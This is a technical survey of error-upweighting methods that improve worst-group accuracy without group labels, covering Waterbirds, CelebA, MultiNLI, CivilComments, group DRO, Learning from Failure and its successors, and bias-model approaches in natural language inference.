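# Improving minority-group performance without group labels by upweighting errors

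## Groups, shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Error upweighting is a family of methods for training classifiers to perform well on small groups of examples as well as on average. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as a photograph to a kind of bird or an online comment to "toxic" or "not toxic". Ordinary training can produce a network that scores well overall but fails on a small part of the data, because it has learned a pattern that holds for most training examples but has little to do with the task. Error upweighting methods train a first model, take its mistakes as a sign of which examples lie in that part of the data, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. No one has to label the training examples by group beforehand.

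### The Waterbirds example

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training images therefore fall into four very unequal groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

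*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained a standard image network on these pictures in the ordinary way. The network's average accuracy on new images was 97.3%. It was 96.3% accurate for waterbirds on water and 99.3% for landbirds on land, but only 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 73.3% for landbirds on water.

The 97.3% is a weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare combinations would otherwise have too few images to measure. They then weight each combination's accuracy by its share of the training data. The same network's unweighted accuracy on the test images would be about 86%.

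Some terms follow from the example. A *group* is the set of examples that share a class label $y$ and a value $a$ of a second attribute, here the background, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The background is a *shortcut*, or spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The bird's own shape and plumage are *core features*, which predict the label in every group. Examples that the shortcut classifies correctly are *bias-aligned* (4,555 of the training images), and those that it classifies wrongly are *bias-conflicting* (the other 240). *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on whichever group it handles worst:

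$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{group } g\big).$$

A classifier that labeled birds using only the background would be right on 95.0% of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about birds.

How strongly the training data push towards the shortcut can be worked out from the counts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe each input $x$ by its core features and its attribute $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a class into three factors:

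$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor is the bias from the attribute, and the last factor is the bias from unequal class sizes. If we ignore the core features, the odds that a Waterbirds picture with a land background shows a landbird are 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. A factor of 3.3 comes from landbirds being the more common class, and a factor of 19 comes from the background. Weighting the two classes equally would remove the factor of 3.3 but not the factor of 19.

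The 72.6% also depends on how the network was trained. Sagawa and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network until it fitted every training image, got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got 85.5% from ordinary training, after trying 50 random combinations of training settings and keeping the one that did best on the worst group of a held-out set. An improvement over ordinary training can therefore differ by 25 points depending on the baseline, so I would not compare gains across papers without checking which baseline each one used.

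### Two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that sum, so a model can do badly on all of them with little effect on the average.

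Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, replaces the average with the worst of the group averages:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples that belong to group $g$. The same objective protects against every possible change in the mix of groups, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than its worst member. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group. After each batch it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. All of this requires a group label on every training example.

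Group DRO can lose its advantage over ERM when a large network fits its training data perfectly. Once every loss is close to zero, so is the worst group's loss, and the two objectives barely differ. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% for both methods when they trained to that point. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which keeps the network from memorizing, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. Because memorization affects small groups more, a further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With these options tuned, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues treat such figures as a ceiling for methods that lack group labels in training, as does much of the later literature.

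### The other three datasets

Most experiments in this field use Waterbirds and three other datasets. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list the group sizes for all four in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*.

| Dataset | Class | Second attribute | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% |
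| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
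| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | non-toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% |
| | non-toxic | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% |

In CelebA, the task is to classify whether the celebrity in a photograph of a face is blond. Gender is the shortcut, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men are. Liu and colleagues' ERM model had an average accuracy of 95.6% but classified only 47.2% of the blond men correctly. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the 47.2% has a sampling error of three or four points.

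In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The paid workers who wrote the sentences tended to use negation for contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a shortcut. When the second sentence contains one of these words, 76% of pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise. ERM's accuracy is 82.4% on average and 67.9% on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation. Its accuracy is 80.4% on the smallest group, entailment pairs with a negation, so the smallest group is not necessarily the worst.

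CivilComments contains about 450,000 online forum comments that crowdworkers labeled for toxicity and for mentions of demographic identities. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included the version used here in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. Their ERM model had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

Papers define the groups in CivilComments differently, so their worst-group accuracies are not directly comparable. Koh and colleagues combine eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, White) with two labels to make 16 groups. These overlap, since a comment about a Muslim woman belongs under two identities, and a comment that mentions no identity belongs to none of the 16. Other papers combine the labels with whether a comment mentions any of the identities, which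 gives the four groups in the table. Worst-group accuracy will usually be lower over 16 narrow groups than over four broad ones. Liu and colleagues report 69.9% for group DRO, which they scored on the 16 groups but had to train on the four because it cannot handle overlapping groups. LaBonte and colleagues list 80.4% for group DRO on the four. The training runs differed as well, so the gap of ten points is not all due to scoring, but LaBonte and colleagues thought the mismatch serious enough to leave other authors' 16-group results out of their comparison. Yang and colleagues use another version, with eight attributes and 148,304 training comments, compared with 269,038 in the table.

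The four datasets also differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Yang and colleagues distinguish between spurious correlation, where an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in testing, attribute imbalance, where some attribute value is rare, and class imbalance. They classify only Waterbirds and CelebA as containing a spurious correlation. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, and CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance.

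The split into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples is hard to apply to some datasets for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues use it for Waterbirds and CelebA but see no clear way to do so for MultiNLI, which has three classes, or CivilComments, which has several identities. Even in CelebA, bias-conflicting examples are not always from small groups. If the shortcut is "women are blond, men are not", the bias-conflicting examples are blond men and non-blond women, and non-blond women are the largest group in the data. ERM classifies 95.1% of them correctly. "Bias-conflicting" and "minority" refer to the same examples in Waterbirds, but not always in other datasets.

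### Who has the group labels

Yang and colleagues separate methods by where group labels are available. Group DRO needs them on the whole training set. Several other methods, including *Just Train Twice*, train without group labels but still use them on the validation set, the held-out examples used to compare training settings and decide when to stop. In the most demanding case, no group labels are available at all, and one must choose the training settings by some other measure.

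In this field, "without group labels" nearly always means without group labels in training. Idrissi and colleagues stress that they used a validation set with group labels to choose the best model for every method they compared, including ERM. The Waterbirds validation set is especially helpful for this because it splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, as the test set does. It therefore contains 599 bias-conflicting images, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set drawn at random from the training data would make tuning harder and noisier.

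One practical reason to do without group labels is the work of producing them. In CivilComments, someone has to read every comment and note each identity it mentions. Validation sets take less work to label because they are two to ten times smaller than the training sets in these four cases. LaBonte and colleagues add that when the attribute is gender, religion or race, privacy and fairness concerns can prevent anyone from recording it at all.

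Even with enough money for labeling, people can only label groups they have thought of. Sagawa and colleagues knew that the background mattered in Waterbirds because they had put it there. Someone with a new collection of images may not know whether a classifier will rely on the background, the texture or a stray marking. Liu and colleagues concede that even labeling a validation set requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

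### The assumption behind the methods

All these methods try to infer from the model's behaviour what the missing group labels would have shown. They assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core features, so that a model with limited capacity or brief training fits the shortcut first. Such a model would be right on the bias-aligned examples and wrong mostly on the bias-conflicting ones, so its mistakes could stand in for group labels. Limiting the model is essential because the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end classified practically every training example correctly, which left almost no mistakes to use.

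The assumption holds best on Waterbirds. A first model that had learned only the background would misclassify exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images, 56 of which are waterbirds on land. In CelebA, however, most women are not blond, so a model that used only gender would be most accurate if it predicted "not blond" for everyone. It would misclassify all 24,267 blond people, and only 1,387 of them, about one in seventeen, are men.

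## Learning from Failure: a biased network guides a second one

A fully trained network makes few or no mistakes to upweight, so *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains a first network to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. The method, called LfF, trains a second network alongside it, with more weight on the examples where the first does badly. LfF needs no list of mistakes because it computes each weight from the two networks' losses.

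### When a shortcut does harm

The method grew out of an experiment on Colored MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits that Nam and colleagues tinted. Each digit has its own color. In the main version, 99% of a digit's training images have that color and the other 1% have one of the nine remaining colors. The test set contains every digit in every color equally often, so color doesn't help predict the digit. Accuracy on such a set is called *unbiased accuracy*. It averages over all groups, so it can be high even if the classifier does very badly on one group.

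A network trained to predict the digit had an unbiased accuracy of 50.34%, compared with 96.41% for one trained on data in which digit and color were unrelated. Nam and colleagues then swapped the two attributes, making color the target and the digit the potential shortcut. The correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation.

The same happened with Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs ten kinds of object in small photographs with ten types of distortion, such as snow, fog and pixelation. The correlation cut accuracy from 80.00% to 22.72% when the network had to name the object, but only from 99.62% to 98.34% when it had to name the distortion. Nam and colleagues call the harmful cases "malignant" and the harmless ones "benign". They conclude that a correlated attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. This could be circular,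 since one could call an attribute "easy" simply because the network preferred it. The scores without any correlation provide some independent evidence, because the networks learned color better than digits, and distortions much better than objects.

The training losses show that the preference develops early. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples falls quickly to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first, and starts to fall only once the aligned loss is near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. So a network's early losses contain information about which examples conflict with the shortcut, but ordinary training gradually erases this information.

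### How the two networks train

LfF tries to keep the first network in that early state. It trains a biased network $f_B$ and a debiased network $f_D$ together, as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Update $f_B$ with a loss that favors examples it already classifies well.
3. Give each example in the batch a weight based on its loss under $f_B$ and its loss under $f_D$.
4. Update $f_D$ with the ordinary loss multiplied by these weights.
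5. Repeat with the next batch, and keep $f_D$ as the final classifier.

The loss in step 2 is *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE). The ordinary loss for classification, cross-entropy (CE), is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. GCE replaces it with

$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to zero. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$:

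$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Nam and colleagues use $q=0.7$. An example with $p=0.9$ then keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%.

A hard example can still count more than an easy one under GCE, but by less than under cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.1 for the easy example and 0.9 for the hard one. GCE changes these to 0.093 and 0.180, so the hard example's push is about twice as strong as the easy one's instead of nine times. At $p=0.01$ the push is only 0.039, less than that of the easy example. Since aligned examples outnumber conflicting ones by 99 to 1, this change is enough to let them dominate the training of $f_B$. Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed GCE in 2018 for training on data with wrong labels,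 and Nam and colleagues used their value of $q$ without tuning it.

The weight in step 3 is a "relative difficulty score":

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

Suppose a red "7" has a loss of 3.0 under the biased network, which associates red with another digit, and a loss of 1.0 under the debiased network. Its weight is $3.0/4.0=0.75$. A "7" in its usual color might have losses of 0.05 and 0.5, for a weight of $0.05/0.55\approx 0.09$. The red "7" counts about eight times as much. An example with the same loss under both networks has a weight of 0.5, however large that loss is. To make the weights less erratic, Nam and colleagues compute them from a running average of each example's losses.

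An eightfold difference in weight is too small to offset a 99-to-1 imbalance. If each of the 600 conflicting images in Colored MNIST had a weight of 0.75 and each of the 59,400 aligned images had a weight of 0.09, the conflicting images would have only about 8% of the total weight. For the two groups to have equal total weight, the aligned images would need an average weight of about 0.008, so their loss under $f_B$ would have to be about 130 times smaller than under $f_D$. The method therefore depends on a first network that fits the aligned examples extremely well and the conflicting ones hardly at all.

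### Results

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned training examples from 95% to 99.5% and averaged three runs for each setting. They used small networks, with three hidden layers for the digits and a 20-layer image network for the objects. The table gives unbiased accuracy for the digits and for one of two sets of distortions.

| Dataset | Aligned share | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
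| Colored MNIST | 95.0% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| | 98.0% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| | 99.0% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| | 98.0% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| | 99.0% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF beats ERM in every case, with the largest margin on Colored MNIST when conflicting examples are rarest. It also beats group DRO, even though group DRO has the group labels, perhaps partly because these datasets are hard for group DRO. Colored MNIST, for example, has 100 groups, one for each combination of ten digits and ten colors. When 99.5% of the images have their digit's usual color, the 300 conflicting images are spread over 90 groups, or about three per group.

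LfF improves unbiased accuracy but does worse than ERM on aligned images, which have little effect on that measure because they make up only a tenth of the Colored MNIST test set. Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the conflicting images alone, which at the 99% setting is 44.83% for ERM and 74.19% for LfF. It follows that ERM was right on almost all aligned images and LfF on only about 72%. On new data with the same mix as the training set, LfF would be less accurate than ERM by more than 25 points.

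Nam and colleagues also tested LfF on CelebA, using the official validation split as the test set. For hair color, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 70.25% with ERM to 84.24%, close to group DRO's 85.43%. Accuracy on the conflicting examples rose from 52.52% to 81.24%. On a second task, detecting heavy makeup with gender as the shortcut, accuracy on conflicting examples rose from 33.75% to 45.48%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

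Learning from Failure introduces a more realistic test, BAR (biased action recognition), with photographs of six actions that usually happen in particular places, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. The 1,941 images that crowdworkers judged to show the usual place became the training set, and the other 654 became the test set. Average accuracy was 51.85% for ERM and 62.98% for LfF. ReBias, a method that finds shortcuts with a network limited to small patches of an image, reached 59.74%.

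The method works much better when the biased network is trained with GCE. When Nam and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network's accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99% fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, close to the 50.34% of plain ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.37% to 25.15%, compared with 22.72% for ERM. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy also learns some of the conflicting examples. If both networks learn the same things at the same speed, their losses match, every weight is close to 0.5, and the second network in effect receives ordinary training.

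How the two networks are combined also matters. Nam and colleagues kept the biased network but replaced the weights with the rule from RUBi, a method for answering questions about images. That rule uses the biased model's output to mask the main model's predictions. Accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 52.41%.

### What the method assumes

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that LfF still uses human knowledge, because someone has to judge that the network will learn the unwanted attribute before the target. They point out that this yes-or-no judgement takes much less effort than labeling every image. They also assume that the training data contain some conflicting examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) groups LfF with methods that make an "educated guess" about the bias. The guess is not guaranteed to be right, and if it is wrong, the method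 may make no progress.

BAR does not fit the second assumption well, because its training set was meant to contain only actions in their typical places. Nam and colleagues suggest that LfF helped there by emphasizing relatively hard training images, a less specific explanation than the one for Colored MNIST. In 2022, another team trained on versions of BAR with a known share of conflicting images. When that share was 1%, LfF scored 70.16% and ERM 70.55%, so LfF no longer had an advantage.

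*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) also reports a case where LfF lowered accuracy. The task was to classify face photographs from the BFFHQ dataset as young or old, where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. With 1% conflicting examples, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from ERM's 60.96% to 69.24%. With 5%, LfF lowered it from 82.88% to 79.80%. When conflicting examples are more common, ERM already learns from them, so the weights have less to correct.

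### More varied conflicting examples

Even perfect weights cannot add information that the conflicting examples lack. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, varied the number of distinct conflicting images separately from how often the network trained on them. They took the conflicting images from a version of Colored MNIST where these made up either 1% or 5% of the data, and filled either 1% or 50% of every training batch with them.

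| Conflicting images in the dataset | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| 5% | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |

Training on five times as many distinct images, even though they were shown rarely, helped more than filling half of every batch with images from the smaller set. A network trained repeatedly on the same few images can memorize them without learning the shape of a digit. This limits every method that only reweights examples, even one that uses perfect group labels.

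The remedy is to make new conflicting examples out of aligned ones. Two encoders each turn an image into a list of numbers, one meant to capture the core features and the other the shortcut. They learn this division through LfF's losses, with GCE for the shortcut branch and weighted cross-entropy for the core branch. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the shortcut features among the images in a batch. The core features of a "7" may then be paired with the color of a "3", and the core branch must still predict "7".

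On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, this raised accuracy to 81.73%, from 61.89% for LfF in the same experiments. The gains were smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (33.07% to 36.49%) and on the conflicting faces in BFFHQ (62.2% to 63.87%). Shuffling from the first step gave 72.29% on Colored MNIST, slightly worse than the 74.03% without any shuffling, presumably because the encoders had not yet separated the two kinds of features.

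### Cleaner data for the biased network

The conflicting examples also interfere with the biased network's training by teaching it core features. Lee, Park and colleagues measured the effect by using the known bias labels to remove some of these examples from the biased network's training data, while the second network still trained on everything. When the biased network trained on all examples with ordinary cross-entropy, the second network's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 58.48%. It rose to 73.87% when 60% of the conflicting examples remained and to 81.58% when 20% did. But when they also cut the aligned examples to 20%, accuracy fell to 63.21%, so the biased network needs plenty of aligned data.

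BiasEnsemble, their method, does the filtering without labels. It trains five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each, a small addition to the 50,000 steps of the main training. It then discards every example to which at least three of the five assign a probability below 0.99 for the correct class. The biased network trains on what is left, with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, while the second network trains as it does in LfF. At 1% conflicting examples, unbiased accuracy rose on all four datasets:

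| Dataset | ERM | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.14% | 76.81% | 81.17% |
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.24% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats (shortcut: fur color) | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% |
| BAR | 70.55% | 70.16% | 73.36% |

The filter can be inaccurate and still work. On BFFHQ it removed about 76% of the conflicting examples and 8% of the aligned ones, but aligned examples are so common that they still made up about 91% of what it removed. The removed examples would be a poor set to upweight, but leaving them out of the biased network's training does little harm. On BAR, where the filter left about half of the conflicting examples in place, the gain over LfF was the smallest of the four.

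These scores are each run's best accuracy on the test set, so a user without such a test set might not reach them. They also differ from earlier results. LfF's accuracy on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images was 74.01% in the original work, 61.89% in the 2021 experiments and 76.81% here, although ERM's stayed between 50% and 52%. The feature-swapping method beat LfF on BFFHQ in 2021 but scored lower in the 2022 runs, with 66.00% against LfF's 69.24%. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

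### Committees of biased classifiers

*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the instability of a single biased network more directly. On CelebA, the share of conflicting examples among such a network's mistakes varied strongly with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points between random starting values. The method replaces the single network with a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers, each trained on its own random subset of the data. Each CelebA subset has 300 examples, with only two or three blond men on average, so most committee members learn the shortcut.

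The weight of an example depends on the share $c$ of the committee that classifies it correctly:

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{c+0.02}.$$

An example has a weight of 0.98 if every committee member classifies it correctly, 1.9 if half do, and 50 if none do. The committee also uses the main classifier's predictions as training targets, so conflicting examples that the main classifier has learned to classify become easier for the committee, and their weights fall.

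All the classifiers use features from a network trained without class labels, so some of the improvement could come from the features alone. On CelebA, ordinary training on these features raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 70.25% to 80.48%, and the committee raised it to 88.90%. The features alone did not help the worst group, where accuracy was 38.5% with ordinary training and 85.5% with the committee. In the same comparison, LfF reached 70.6% on the worst group with a larger network.

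But LfF did worse than ERM on ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of everyday photographs, with an unbiased accuracy of 85.0% compared with 88.8%. The committee scored 93.04%, but ordinary training on the same features scored 93.18%, so the weighting did not improve accuracy. For CelebA and BAR, Kim and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on conflicting validation examples, which requires knowing which examples conflict.

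Two papers from 2024 found similar trade-offs. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* reports that a biased classifier trained for too long also learns the target, while one trained for fewer than about ten epochs (passes through the data) may not predict accurately enough to give useful weights. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* tests several methods on a medical dataset with 99% aligned images. ERM correctly classified 99.03% of the aligned test images but only 4.93% of the conflicting ones. LfF scored 77.50% and 64.38%, with standard deviations of about 11 and 9 points between runs. A method that uses a council of biased classifiers had similar aligned accuracy to LfF (75.11%) but higher conflicting accuracy (81.20%).

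According to *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), an initial model is still the usual way to separate the examples when group labels are available only for tuning. Some recent methods use other signals. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks for minority examples based on how the examples cluster, then samples evenly from the majority and minority it has found. *BiasEdit* (2026) searches for attributes statistically tied to the class and edits them in the images. Like the feature swapping of 2021, this turns aligned examples into new conflicting ones, so the classifier no longer has to rely on the few in the dataset.

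## Weak models and forgotten examples in language tasks

Researchers working on natural language inference, the task behind MultiNLI, had much the same idea at about the same time as Learning from Failure. They call the first sentence of each pair the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*. Besides negation, MultiNLI has a shortcut based on word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment.

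### The HANS test set

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the overlap rule holds in MultiNLI's full training set of 392,702 pairs. They found complete overlap in 2,158 pairs labeled as entailment and in only 261 with another label, so about one training pair in 1,500 contradicts the rule. Of these 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (such as "I don't care" and "I care"). A model could learn a separate rule for those 133 pairs and keep the overlap rule.

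Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but follows from it in only half of the pairs. HANS tests three versions of the overlap rule, with 10,000 pairs for each. The broadest version ignores word order, so it fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The other two apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced", "The lawyer danced") or a complete clause of it ("If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", "The actor slept").

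A model that always follows the rule gets the entailed half right and the other half wrong, so it scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and all came close to this pattern. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both halves, so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

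BERT can learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs of the same types as those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. But researchers can write such pairs only after they discover the shortcut.

### Three ways to use a biased model

The first methods that changed the training instead of the data also required researchers to know the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a biased model by hand, a linear classifier that used only a few measures of word overlap. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, tried three biased models. One used only the hypothesis, one ignored word order, and one used hand-picked features such as overlap and negation. Both papers use the biased model's predictions to change the loss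 of a main model, and use only the main model on new data.

The simplest way to use the biased model is *example reweighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by $1-b_y$, where $b_y$ is the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct class $y$. An example with $b_y=0.8$ has a weight of 0.2, and one with $b_y=0.1$ has a weight of 0.9.

A *product of experts* instead multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class $c$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

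$$\hat p_c=\frac{b_c\,p_c}{\sum_k b_k\,p_k},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log \hat p_y,$$

where $p_c$ is the main model's probability. Training updates only the main model.

Suppose the biased model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying these class by class gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, which sum to 0.45, so the combined probability of the first class is $0.40/0.45\approx 0.89$. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.12, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. If the biased model were more confident and output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the loss would fall to 0.01 and the example would hardly affect training. But if the second class is correct, combining the main model with the biased model's original output raises the loss from 1.20 to 2.71.

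The product also keeps training the main model on examples it already gets right but the biased model gets wrong. Training pushes up the correct class's score with a strength of $1-\hat p_y$. If the main model gives the second class a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the strength is 0.33, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training. If the biased model gives every class the same probability, the product reduces to ordinary training.

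Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' theorem. If the shortcut features and the rest of the input are independent once the class is known, then

$$P(c\mid x)\propto \frac{P(c\mid x_{\text{shortcut}})\;P(c\mid x_{\text{rest}})}{P(c)}.$$

The biased model supplies the first factor, so the main model has to learn only the second. The denominator hardly matters in MultiNLI because the classes are about equally common. He et al. reach the same loss by adding the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities, so the main model fits what the biased model leaves unexplained.

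The third approach, *confidence regularization*, comes from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020). It first trains a "teacher" model in the ordinary way, then trains the main model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Where the biased model is confident and correct, the method makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, so the main model still learns from these examples but becomes less confident about them. With a hand-made overlap model as the biased model, this gained about seven points on HANS while maintaining accuracy on MultiNLI.

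Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MultiNLI and found cases where the first two approaches work poorly. In one case, an extra word usually ruled out one of the three classes without identifying the correct one. The biased model so often gave the correct class a probability of about 50% that the weights were nearly equal across examples. Reweighting reached 70.4% on test data where the extra word was random, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product.

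In another case, a second added word indicated whether the shortcut was reliable, which violates the independence assumption. When the shortcut was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction, and gave the class that model predicted a probability of 22.5% instead of 33%. A variant in which the main model learns how much weight to give the biased model's prediction raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. On HANS, however, this variant scored 64.0%, below the plain product's 67.9%.

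### Finding hard examples without naming the shortcut

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) track mistakes during training instead of designing a biased model by hand. They call an example *forgettable* if the model classifies it correctly at some point and wrongly later, or never classifies it correctly. For five epochs, they train a simple model that ignores word order, and they check every example after each epoch. On MultiNLI, they find 63,390 forgettable examples, or 16% of the training set.

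Both known shortcuts are weaker among the forgettable examples. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negative word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. Word overlap is normally higher for entailments than for other pairs, but it is lower in this subset.

The second step is to fine-tune BERT on the whole training set for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more at a smaller learning rate. *Just Train Twice* instead starts a new model for the second round. The extra round on forgettable examples raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%. An extra round on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6%, so the choice of examples accounts for most of the gain. Using BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples raised accuracy less, to 68.9%.

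Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, get a biased model by training BERT on very little data. They had added an artificial shortcut to part of MultiNLI and found that, early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples where the shortcut held and wrong on nearly all where it failed. A model stopped at that point is too unsure of its predictions to be useful, so they instead train a model on 2,000 examples for three epochs. They then apply it to the rest of the training set and use its probabilities in any of the three ways above.

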